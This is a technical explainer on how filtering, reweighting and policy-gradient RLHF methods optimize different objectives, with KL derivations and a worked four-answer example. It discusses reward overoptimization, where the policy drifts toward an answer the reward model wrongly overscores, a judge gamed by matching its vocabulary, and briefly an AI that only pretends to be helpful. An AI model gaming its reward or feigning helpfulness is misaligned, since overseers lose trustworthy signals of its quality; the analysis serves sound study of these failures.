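# What filtering and reweighting methods optimize compared with policy-gradient RLHF

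## The task, the four methods and one worked example

A language model answers a prompt by assigning a probability to every possible answer and sampling one. After pretraining on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers, the model can often produce a good answer, but not every time. Developers can improve the odds if they have a reward signal, which is anything that gives an answer a numerical score. For a math problem, the signal can be a program that compares the final result with the known one. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the general name for improving a language model with a signal based on human preferences.

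There are four common ways to use a reward signal. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains the model on the answers that pass a filter. Reward-weighted regression trains it on all the answers, with more weight on the higher-scoring ones. Policy-gradient RLHF adjusts the model in small steps, each in the direction that raises its expected reward. All four make high-scoring answers more common, but they optimize different objectives. The differences matter most when the reward signal contains errors or when several quite different answers are equally good.

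### Policy, reference model and reward

The policy, π, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers, where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the language-model version as simpler than the classical one. The prompt is the situation, and the whole answer is a single action that receives one reward at the end. The reference model, π0, is the model before optimization, and the policy's distance is measured from it. In RLHF, the reference model is most often the model immediately after instruction tuning.

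The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes, and true quality is what people wanted that score to measure. The proxy usually comes from a reward model. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference, so adding 5 to every score would fit the same comparisons equally well, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

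True quality is harder to measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealization and says that independently written tests or expert review have to stand in for it. The proxy score can improve a great deal while performance on the task does not. In one production system that Wahi describes, an AI judge passed 23.1% of the system's rationales before a prompt revision and 80.0% after it, because the new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

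### KL divergence, in both directions

All the comparisons to come need a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The sum is over all answers y, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The value is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The terms are weighted by p, so an answer with zero probability under p adds nothing to the sum, whatever its probability under q. Swapping p and q can therefore change the result.

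Suppose a target distribution gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

- Reverse KL, KL(policy || target), averages over the policy's own samples: 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64 nats.
- Forward KL, KL(target || policy), averages over the target's samples: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61 nats.

The policy gives the second answer almost no probability. If that probability fell to zero, reverse KL would rise only to ln 2, about 0.69, while forward KL would become infinite. Forward KL therefore heavily penalizes a policy that misses answers the target contains. Reverse KL penalizes such omissions less, but it heavily penalizes a policy that produces answers to which the target gives almost no probability.

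RLHF also uses a KL divergence, KL(π || π0), as a penalty to keep the policy π close to the reference model π0. To estimate it, a training program draws answers from the policy, computes ln π(y) − ln π0(y) for each, and averages the results. The value for a single answer can be negative, even though the true average cannot. Lambert calls this penalty a reverse KL and Wahi calls the same quantity a forward KL, so the order of the two arguments is a safer guide than the label.

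### The four procedures

Best-of-n sampling happens when a user asks for an answer:

1. Draw n answers to the prompt from π0.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, choosing at random among ties.

The model does not change, and every new prompt requires enough computation to generate n answers. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

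Rejection sampling fine-tuning begins the same way but then trains the model on the selected outputs. Variants are called RAFT, expert iteration and filtered behavior cloning.

1. Draw several answers to each of many prompts from the current model.
2. Score them.
3. Keep the answers that pass a filter and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune on the kept answers with the ordinary supervised loss, which raises the log-probability of each of them.

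Developers can stop there or start again from the new model. The choice of filter can change which prompts the model learns from as well as which answers. With a right-or-wrong checker, the version in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) keeps every answer that the checker accepts. With a graded reward model, Lambert distinguishes keeping the best answer to each prompt from keeping the best answers overall. In his example, with five prompts and four answers each, the per-prompt rule selects one answer to every prompt. The overall rule selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best answer scored 0.6.

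The number of answers sampled per prompt varies widely. Lambert reports successful runs with 10 to 30 or more. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, sampled only four. It collected about a million filtered examples this way between two stages of reinforcement learning, then used them to retrain from the clean pretraining checkpoint instead of the model that had produced them.

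Reward-weighted regression replaces the filter with a sliding scale:

1. Draw answers from the current policy.
2. Score them.
3. Turn each reward r into a positive weight, commonly exp(r/β).
4. Fit the policy to all the answers by maximizing the weighted sum of their log-probabilities, then repeat.

The constant β is a temperature. A small β makes the weights very unequal, and a large one makes them nearly the same. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) developed the method for robot arms, which cannot safely try random movements and need to learn without sudden jumps. The exponential form above follows *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019).

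The weights must not be negative, because a negative weight lets the loss fall without limit as the probability of the bad answer approaches zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, met this problem when they multiplied a language model's loss directly by signed rewards. Training collapsed, and they had to use a bounded loss instead.

Policy-gradient RLHF does use negative multipliers, and it draws new samples as it goes:

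1. Draw answers to a batch of prompts from the current policy.
2. Score each answer, and subtract a penalty of β[ln π(y) − ln π0(y)], using a frozen copy of the reference model.
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average score of the answers to the same prompt. The remainder is the answer's advantage.
4. Take a small gradient step that makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

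The objective is to maximize the expected reward minus β KL(π || π0). The KL coefficient β again sets how much reward counts against closeness to π0. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this, also limits the size of each update. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.01 for Meta's two smaller chat models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced cases where the reward model gave high scores but people gave low ratings. These values of β depend on the scale of the reward, so they do not carry over directly to other projects. The team had first standardized the reward scores, partly to balance them properly against the penalty.

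Policy-gradient training no longer always includes a KL penalty. Lambert observes that many training programs for reasoning models switch it off, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers that report better performance without it (β = 0). Anyone judging a policy-gradient run therefore has to check whether it used the penalty.

### What the procedures share and where they part

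The three methods that change the model's weights each take a sampled answer, find the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely, and multiply that direction by a number. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) builds up to policy gradients in three steps, each with a different multiplier. The multiplier is first one for every answer that survives rejection sampling, then a weight that reflects how good the answer is, and finally a reward minus a baseline, which can be negative.

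| Method | Changes the weights? | Learns from failed samples? | Names a KL penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | No | No, it discards them | No |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Yes | No, it discards them | No |
| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | Yes, with a small positive weight | No, though β plays a related part |
| Policy-gradient RLHF | Yes | Yes, it makes them less likely | Usually, but many recent runs set it to zero |

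The entry on failed samples for reward-weighted regression assumes exponential weights. If the weight is instead the reward itself and failed samples get zero reward, they have no effect on training, and the method becomes rejection sampling fine-tuning.

Discarding failed attempts removes most of the training data when the model usually fails. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) trained software agents on recorded attempts to repair real programs. Leaving out the unsuccessful attempts improved the share of problems solved by 2.4%. Keeping them, but training only on the steps that a second model judged correct, improved it by 3.7%. The gain is modest and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that failed attempts often contain usable steps.

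The methods also differ in how many answers they sample per prompt and how recently the sampling model was updated, which Touvron and colleagues call breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers per prompt, all from the model as it stood at the start of the round. PPO, as they ran it, draws one answer per prompt, but from a policy updated in the previous step. They add that the difference is smaller when rejection sampling runs for several rounds.

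### One prompt, four answers

A very small example is enough to show most of the differences. One prompt has four possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability π0 | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |

A is the model's usual answer, and it is wrong. B and C are right and equally good, but C is rarer. D is worthless, but the reward model mistakenly gives it the highest score, perhaps because it is long and confident. The reference model's mean proxy reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.42, and its mean true quality is 0.38.

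A policy that always answered B would have a proxy reward of 1 and a true quality of 1, at a distance KL(π || π0) of ln(1/0.30) = 1.20 nats. A policy that always answered D would have a proxy reward of 2 and a true quality of 0, at a distance of ln(1/0.02) = 3.91 nats. In this example, keeping the policy close to the reference model helps because the reward model's error lies far from the reference model. This does not hold in general. Wahi points out that an exploit can also lie close to the reference model, where a small shift of probability can reach it.

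Suppose that four draws give A, A, B and D. (Four draws include D about 8% of the time.) Best-of-n returns D. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on D alone if it keeps the best answer, or on B and D if it keeps everything with a reward of at least 1. Reward-weighted regression with β = 1 trains on all four, with weights of 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. A first policy-gradient step, when π still equals π0 and the penalty is zero, subtracts the average reward of 0.75. The two A's then have an advantage of −0.75, B has +0.25 and D has +1.25. Every method favors D in this batch, but they treat A and B quite differently. What they do over many batches does not follow from a single draw, and it calls for three questions about each method:

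1. Which distribution does it aim at? For some methods the answer is the tilted distribution, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). For others it is a different distribution, and the procedure does not make it obvious.
2. What keeps it near the reference model? It may be an explicit penalty, a limit on the number of samples, or only the decision to stop training.
3. What happens if it runs longer? This can mean a larger n, more rounds or more gradient steps. In the example, the things to watch are whether D takes over (reward overoptimization) and whether C disappears although it is as good as B (mode collapse). Losses can also turn up where nobody was measuring: the third round of Llama 2's rejection sampling, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues dealt with that by bringing back the best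 samples from all the earlier rounds.

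## Treating reward as evidence: the bound behind all four methods

Control as inference turns reward maximization into a probability problem. Suppose someone draws an answer from the reference model, inspects it and reports only that it was good. We treat the reward as evidence about goodness and infer the distribution over answers given that report. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account for agents that take many actions in sequence. A language model's whole answer is a single action, so a shorter derivation is enough. It produces a target distribution and an inequality. KL-regularized RL and the two supervised methods use the inequality in different ways, and best-of-n can be compared with the target.

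### From reward to posterior

Let G be the event "this answer is good", and suppose that its probability grows exponentially with the reward:

P(G | y) = c · exp(r(y)/β)

The constant c keeps every probability at or below 1. Each increase of β in reward makes an answer about 2.72 times as likely to count as good. Reward models don't require this exponential relationship. Levine admits that it may look "peculiar and arbitrary" and defends it by the result it leads to. In the worked example with β = 1, the largest possible c is exp(−2), so answer A has a 0.135 chance of counting as good, B and C each have 0.368, and D has 1.

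Bayes' rule combines this evidence with a prior, which is the distribution before the evidence arrives. Here the prior is π0. The distribution afterwards, called the posterior, is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution. Z is the average exponentiated reward under the reference model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The constant c cancels, and so does any constant added to all the rewards. The scale of the rewards still matters, since doubling them has the same effect as halving β.

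| Answer | π0 | exp(r), β = 1 | Product | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.337 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.458 |
| C | 0.08 | 2.718 | 0.217 | 0.122 |
| D | 0.02 | 7.389 | 0.148 | 0.083 |

The products add up to Z = 1.781. The mean proxy reward rises from 0.42 under the reference model to 0.75, and the mean true quality rises from 0.38 to 0.58. B remains 3.75 times as likely as C, because they have the same reward. D becomes four times as likely as before.

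A program can sample from this distribution without any training. It draws an answer from π0, accepts it with probability P(G | y), and otherwise draws again. At β = 1 it accepts 24% of the draws, and at β = 0.25 only 2.7%. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that the language-model literature often uses the same name for best-of-n, a different procedure. Exact sampling soon requires too many draws when good answers are rare, which is a reason to train a model to approximate the posterior.

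### The bound and its gap

Training needs an objective that a program can estimate from samples, and Z is a sum over every possible answer. The way around this is to bring in a second distribution, q, which can be anything. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves Z unchanged:

ln Z = ln Σ q(y) · [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average over samples from q. Because the logarithm curves downward, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Taking the log inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

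ln Z ≥ E_q[r]/β − KL(q || π0)

E_q[r] is the mean reward of answers drawn from q. The size of the gap is also known exactly. Since π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · π*(y), substitution gives

ln Z − ( E_q[r]/β − KL(q || π0) ) = KL(q || π*)

The two sides of the bound are equal only when q is the tilted distribution. In the example, with β = 1 and ln Z = 0.58, four choices of q give these values:

| Choice of q | Mean proxy reward | KL from π0 | Lower bound | Gap |
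|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| The tilted distribution | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.78 |
| Always D | 2 | 3.91 | −1.91 | 2.49 |

A policy that always answers B is always right, but at β = 1 it scores worse on the bound than the untrained reference model because the extra reward is smaller than the penalty for moving away from the reference.

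### Keeping the prior fixed: KL-regularized RL

One way to use the bound is to leave π0 as the prior for the whole of training and let q be the policy π. Multiplying the last equation by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π0) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*)

The left-hand side is the objective of policy-gradient RLHF. On the right, only the last term depends on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the tilted distribution. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes ln Z as the theoretical ceiling on performance under the KL constraint. In the example, no policy can get a penalized reward above 0.58.

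The equation contains two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. One is the penalty, which normally grows during training. The other measures how far the policy still is from its target, and it shrinks.

Levine's objective has an entropy bonus where RLHF has the KL penalty. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The objectives differ because Levine assumes a uniform prior, which is reasonable for a robot's movements but over text would make random strings of characters as likely as sentences. Adding β ln π0(y) to the reward turns his objective into the one used in RLHF.

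### Moving the prior: expectation-maximization

The other way to use the bound replaces π0 with the current policy, π_k, and updates it after every round. This is expectation-maximization (EM), and each round has two steps:

1. **E-step.** Compute the posterior with the current policy as the prior, q_k(y) = π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_k. In practice, a program samples answers from π_k and gives each a weight of exp(r/β).
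2. **M-step.** Hold q_k fixed and choose the policy that maximizes Σ q_k(y) ln π(y). This is the ordinary supervised loss with weights on the samples, and it minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(q_k || π).

EM raises ln E_π[exp(r/β)], the log of the policy's average exponentiated reward. The E-step makes the bound equal to this quantity at the current policy. The M-step then raises the bound, and because the quantity is never below the bound, it cannot fall from one round to the next. In the example, one exact round at β = 1 raises it from 0.58 to 0.93. This guarantee assumes exact steps, and with a limited number of samples, a round can lower the quantity.

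Dayan and Hinton (1997) established a guarantee of this kind in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. They mapped a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 onto EM and proved that, under certain conditions, it always increases the mean return, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Ordinary gradient methods don't guarantee this for large steps.

The weights determine whether a guarantee covers the mean reward itself. If the weight is the reward, and rewards are never negative, EM raises the log of the mean reward and so the mean reward too. With exponential weights, the guarantee covers only the mean of exp(r/β), which gives very high scores disproportionate weight. In the example, always answering B gives a mean proxy reward of 1 and an EM objective of 1. Answering A 70% of the time and D 30% of the time gives a higher EM objective, 1.07, even though the mean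 proxy reward is only 0.6.

In the simplest case, a pass-or-fail filter, P(G | y) is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, so Z_k is the acceptance probability and EM raises its logarithm. The E-step samples answers and discards those that fail, and the M-step fine-tunes on the rest. Yao and colleagues derive rejection sampling fine-tuning this way for mathematical reasoning, treating the chain of reasoning before the final answer as the unknown to infer. Gradient ascent can optimize the same objective. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient of the log success rate is the average gradient over successful samples alone. Standard policy-gradient training follows the gradient of the success rate itself. For a single prompt, the two gradients differ only in length.

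### Forward and reverse KL in practice

A single policy-gradient update can push a model in the same direction as a supervised update, even though policy gradients minimize reverse KL and supervised methods minimize forward KL. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy-gradient step with rewards of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty is also a step down the forward KL toward the current posterior, multiplied by the success rate. The labels "reverse" and "forward" describe the objective over a whole run, and they are less informative about diversity than people often think.

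The direction of the KL divergence does matter when the model cannot match its target. In Levine's example, actions lie on a line, with high rewards at −1 and +1 and a low reward at 0, and the policy must be a distribution with a single peak. Forward KL favors covering both good actions, so the fitted peak is centered on 0, the worst choice. Reverse KL favors placing the peak near one of the good actions. A language model is far more flexible and can give high probability to two different answers without favoring some mixture of them. The problem may still appear in milder forms, for instance in a small model trained on answers it cannot reproduce reliably.

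### What keeps each method near the original model

| | KL-regularized RL | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | π0 throughout | The current policy, replaced every round |
| Divergence minimized | Reverse KL to the tilted distribution | Forward KL from the round's posterior |
| Role of β | A permanent price on distance from π0 | A limit on the size of one step |
| Exact result of a very long run | The tilted distribution | Only the highest-reward answers |

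After the first round of EM, π0 no longer appears in the objective. In the example, an exact first round at β = 1 moves the policy only 0.17 nats from π0, but the next round tilts the new policy further. Two exact rounds at β = 1 produce the same distribution as one round at β = 0.5, in which D has a probability of 0.24. A cautious β therefore doesn't keep the final model close to π0 if the developer runs many rounds.

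This behavior is useful when the reward is trustworthy. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) uses an iterative scheme to reach exact solutions of the original optimal control problem. Levine describes this approach as a sequence of regularized problems that ends at the plain maximum-reward solution. With the faulty proxy reward in the example, that solution is always D.

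Restarting from the original weights does not necessarily restore the anchor. Yao and colleagues note that STaR, an early method for training models on their own reasoning, retrains from the pretrained model in each iteration. But the target still moves if the samples come from the latest model. To keep the anchor, the target itself must include π0. This can be done by continuing to draw samples from π0, by adding an explicit KL penalty, or by multiplying each sample's weight by π0(y)/π_k(y), although these ratios can vary enormously for long answers.

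In the special case of a single round that starts from π0, the target is the same tilted distribution as in KL-regularized RL with the same β. A model flexible enough to match that target would therefore learn the same distribution with either method.

### The case for calling it Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied control as inference to language models and concluded that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning them. Without a KL penalty, they argue, the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is optimal for that objective. Adding the KL penalty turns the problem into approximating a distribution, which explains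 why the fine-tuned model can keep the fluency and variety of the original.

As support, they note that reward maximization without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes forward KL and is not equivalent to RL, gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized RL. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes divergence.

The more useful part of the paper for practitioners is that it separates the choice of which distribution the model should have from the choice of which algorithm should approximate it. Exponentiated reward is only one possible target distribution. A developer could instead give zero probability to every answer that contains a curse word and leave the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The algorithm could be training, or a procedure used when the model generates answers, such as filtering.

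In the example, a target that keeps only answers with a reward of at least 1 has probabilities of 0.75 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. Its true quality is 0.95, against 0.58 for the tilted distribution at β = 1, because it removes A completely and ignores the excess reward that D receives. A better training algorithm could not close this gap, because the gap comes from the choice of target. Separating the target from its approximation also helps with diagnosis. If a policy trained at β = 1 produces D 8% of the time, it has approximated its target well and the reward needs fixing. If it produces D 30% of the time, the approximation has failed too, in addition to the problem with the reward.

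### Testing the argument

Korbak and colleagues regard collapse as a flaw even when the favored answer is truly the best. They concede in a footnote that people may care only about the single best output for tasks such as translation, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods using the whole distribution often beat the single most likely output. Both are good reasons for wanting some spread, but they do not show that the reference model's spread is the right one. A developer who needs ten different answers could reward diversity directly. The stronger argument for staying near π0 is that the reward may be wrong, which concerns reward models rather than what a language model essentially is.

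The equivalence also describes the optimum, and real runs often stop before reaching it. The equation for the penalized reward holds for every policy, so any improvement in the objective brings the policy closer to π* in reverse KL. But a half-trained policy may not be the posterior for any larger β. In the example, B is 3.75 times as likely as C in every tilted distribution. If a toy policy with one adjustable score (a logit) per answer takes one exact gradient step of size 1 from π0, the ratio becomes 4.26. This happens because the gradient for each score is proportional to the answer's current probability, so the common answer gains faster than the equally good rare one. The KL penalty does not prevent this in the first step, since its gradient is zero at π0.

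Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues raise the same limitation in *Interactions with other approaches*. They do not believe the formal result carries over to early stopping or to PPO's limit on each update, although they suspect the practical difference is small. They also observe that RL-trained models often settle on one successful kind of answer and neglect others that may be equally good, which should not happen at the theoretical optimum. The ratio between equally rewarded answers is therefore a useful check on a finished run.

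A further weakness is that errors in the reward carry over to the posterior. At β = 1, the reward in the example implies that D is 2.72 times as likely to be good as B, which is false. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two precautions. One is to ask people for the probability that an answer has the desired property and use its logarithm as the reward, so that exponentiating the reward gives back that probability. The other is to use a bounded reward, which limits how far the posterior can depart from the prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and β = 1, no answer can become more than exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as before. Neither precaution determines how the model will behave on new prompts. Hubinger and colleagues note that training for helpfulness could produce a helpful AI or one that pretends to be helpful, if both earn the same reward.

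Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain why, during RLHF training, the mean reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || π0). The tilted distributions partly explain this. For a mild tilt, the gain in reward is approximately σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under π0. In the example, the formula gives a gain of 0.31 at β = 1, and the true gain is 0.33. This does not explain why policies in the middle of training, which need not be tilted distributions, follow a similar curve.

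### Where the optimistic bias arises

Levine warns that the inference view can encourage reckless behavior when chance affects the outcome. Suppose that one action always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 4 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 0.4. Conditioning on a good outcome also conditions on good luck. At β = 1, the inference procedure assigns each action the value ln E[exp(r)], which is 1 for the safe action and 1.85 for the gamble. In effect, the agent assumes that it has some influence over chance events. Levine corrects this by holding the probabilities of those events fixed and letting q vary only in the choice of actions. The lower bound then contains the ordinary mean reward, which is higher for the safe action.

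The problem does not arise for a single written answer with a fixed score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes text generation as deterministic in the sense that once the model has chosen a token, the next context is the old one with that token added. In a dialogue, the next context also depends on what the user writes. Search results and other tool outputs can introduce chance too.

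An inconsistent grader is another source of chance, and it affects even single answers. If the two actions above were two answers with variable scores, exponential weighting would give the unreliable answer an average weight of 6.36 and the reliable one 2.72, so reward-weighted regression would favor the unreliable answer. A policy gradient would favor the reliable one because it averages the rewards themselves. Averaging several scores for each answer before exponentiating reduces the bias.

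## Policy-gradient RLHF: its target and the KL penalty it really applies

Policy-gradient RLHF keeps π0 as its prior throughout training, so the tilted distribution is the optimum of its written objective. Real runs can miss that target. Many set β to 0, which removes the KL penalty that makes the tilted distribution optimal. Others keep the penalty but compute it in a way that gives a different gradient, and so a different optimum.

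### One update

A training program cannot differentiate the reward, which comes from a separate model or a checker. It can differentiate the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and that is enough. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y),

∇E_π[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y) = E_π[ r(y) ∇ln π(y) ]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own samples, so the program can estimate it by multiplying the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by that answer's reward and averaging the results. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token's gradient is multiplied by the same reward, even if the token is part of a mistaken step in an answer that earns a high reward.

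Subtracting a constant baseline b from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because E_π[b ∇ln π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = 0 when the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline reduces noise. Without it, a batch of mediocre answers with positive rewards would push up the probability of every answer in the batch. If the baseline is the average reward of a group of G answers that includes the answer being scored, the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of (G − 1)/G but keeps its direction.

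The KL penalty fits into the same formula:

∇KL(π || π0) = E_π[ ln(π(y)/π0(y)) ∇ln π(y) ]

The program can therefore subtract β ln(π/π0) from the reward and treat the result as an ordinary number.

In the worked example, with one logit per answer, the exact gradients at π0 are −0.252 for A, 0.174 for B, 0.046 for C and 0.032 for D. D has by far the largest advantage, 1.58, but B has the largest positive gradient because it is 15 times as common as D.

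### What PPO and GRPO change

Generating answers is expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches π_old, the policy that drew the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π/π_old, computed for each token, and maximizes

min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ]

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient disappears once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. For a negative advantage, it disappears once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Clipping stops the push but does not pull the policy back. On the first step after sampling, every ρ equals 1 and the update is plain REINFORCE. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes a similar point about very small steps, for which the ratios stay so close to 1 that clipping has almost no effect.

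Clipping is measured relative to π_old, which changes with every batch. If each batch raises D's probability by a factor of 1.2, the point at which clipping begins, 18 batches will raise it from 0.02 to more than 0.5.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but replaces its baseline, which usually comes from a second network trained to predict the reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the batch A, A, B, D, the advantages of −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25 become −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. With rewards of 0 or 1, the division changes the objective because it alters the weight of each prompt. Several recent systems omit the division.

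If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group contributes no reward gradient, leaving only the gradient of the KL penalty, if there is one. In the example, this happens to about 15% of groups of four, mostly because all four answers are A.

Even with these changes, GRPO keeps the weighted form that all the training methods share. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives a version in which clipping can set a token's weight to zero.

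### The optimum without a penalty

When β = 0, the objective is the mean reward alone. In the example, only a policy that always answers D reaches the maximum of 2. The reference model determines where training starts but does not affect this optimum.

The route there is less direct. Exact gradient steps of size 1 on the four logits give:

| Steps | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | True quality | KL from π0 |
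|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.91 |

True quality peaks at step 32, and by step 70, D has more than half the probability. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it level off near 1 and then climb again, which would look like a breakthrough. Stopping early works very well here only because a correct answer is common. If B were the reward model's mistake, the policy would have adopted it within the first few steps.

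A small β is not much better than none. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives D a probability of 99.9%.

D's probability also dips slightly between steps 3 and 16, from 0.024 to 0.020, although D has the highest reward and the mean reward rises at every step. The dip can be far deeper. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the base model produces the best answer with probability at least 1/6, yet REINFORCE drives that probability almost to zero before it recovers. The paper calls this coverage collapse. It occurs even with exact gradients, so noise is not the cause. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the temporary collapse.

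To fix this, they use a strong penalty but repeatedly reset its reference to the latest policy. The changing reference is another form of EM's moving prior, and over many resets it would also lead to D in the example.

### What still holds the policy when β is 0

| Mechanism | Anchor | Works at β = 0? | Limits the total distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in the reward | π0 | No | Yes, it changes the optimum |
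| KL penalty in the loss | π0 | No | Depends on the estimator |
| Clipping | The policy that drew the batch | Yes, when batches are reused | No, it only slows the drift |
| Small steps on fresh samples | The current policy | Yes | No, though they favor nearby solutions |
| Early stopping | π0, through the number of steps | Yes | Yes, for as long as someone stops in time |

The two KL rows assume that π0 is the reference policy, but some papers use a different one. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL coefficient of 0.04 to penalize distance from the policy that generated the batch. When the only reward came at the end of a task, setting the coefficient to zero made the error grow during training. The penalty stabilized the updates, but it would not have prevented a slow drift from the starting model.

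Clipping and the KL penalty can partly replace each other as stabilizers. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without either the ratio or clipping. Training collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, and a sufficiently strong KL loss stabilized it. But a separate GRPO run that used only fresh samples failed even with a KL penalty, and its reward crashed to zero around step 900. According to the paper, a KL penalty limits the average deviation and can miss individual samples that cause very large updates. That run used only one penalty coefficient, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

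### Current practice

Reports on open models from late 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's model, calls removing it common practice and reports that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *GLM-5* (2026), on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says it was dropped from reasoning training to speed up improvement. (The β = 2 in that model's loss function is a limit on the mismatch between the training and sampling software, not a KL penalty.) *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, says the penalty was dropped because the second copy of the model it requires did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used.

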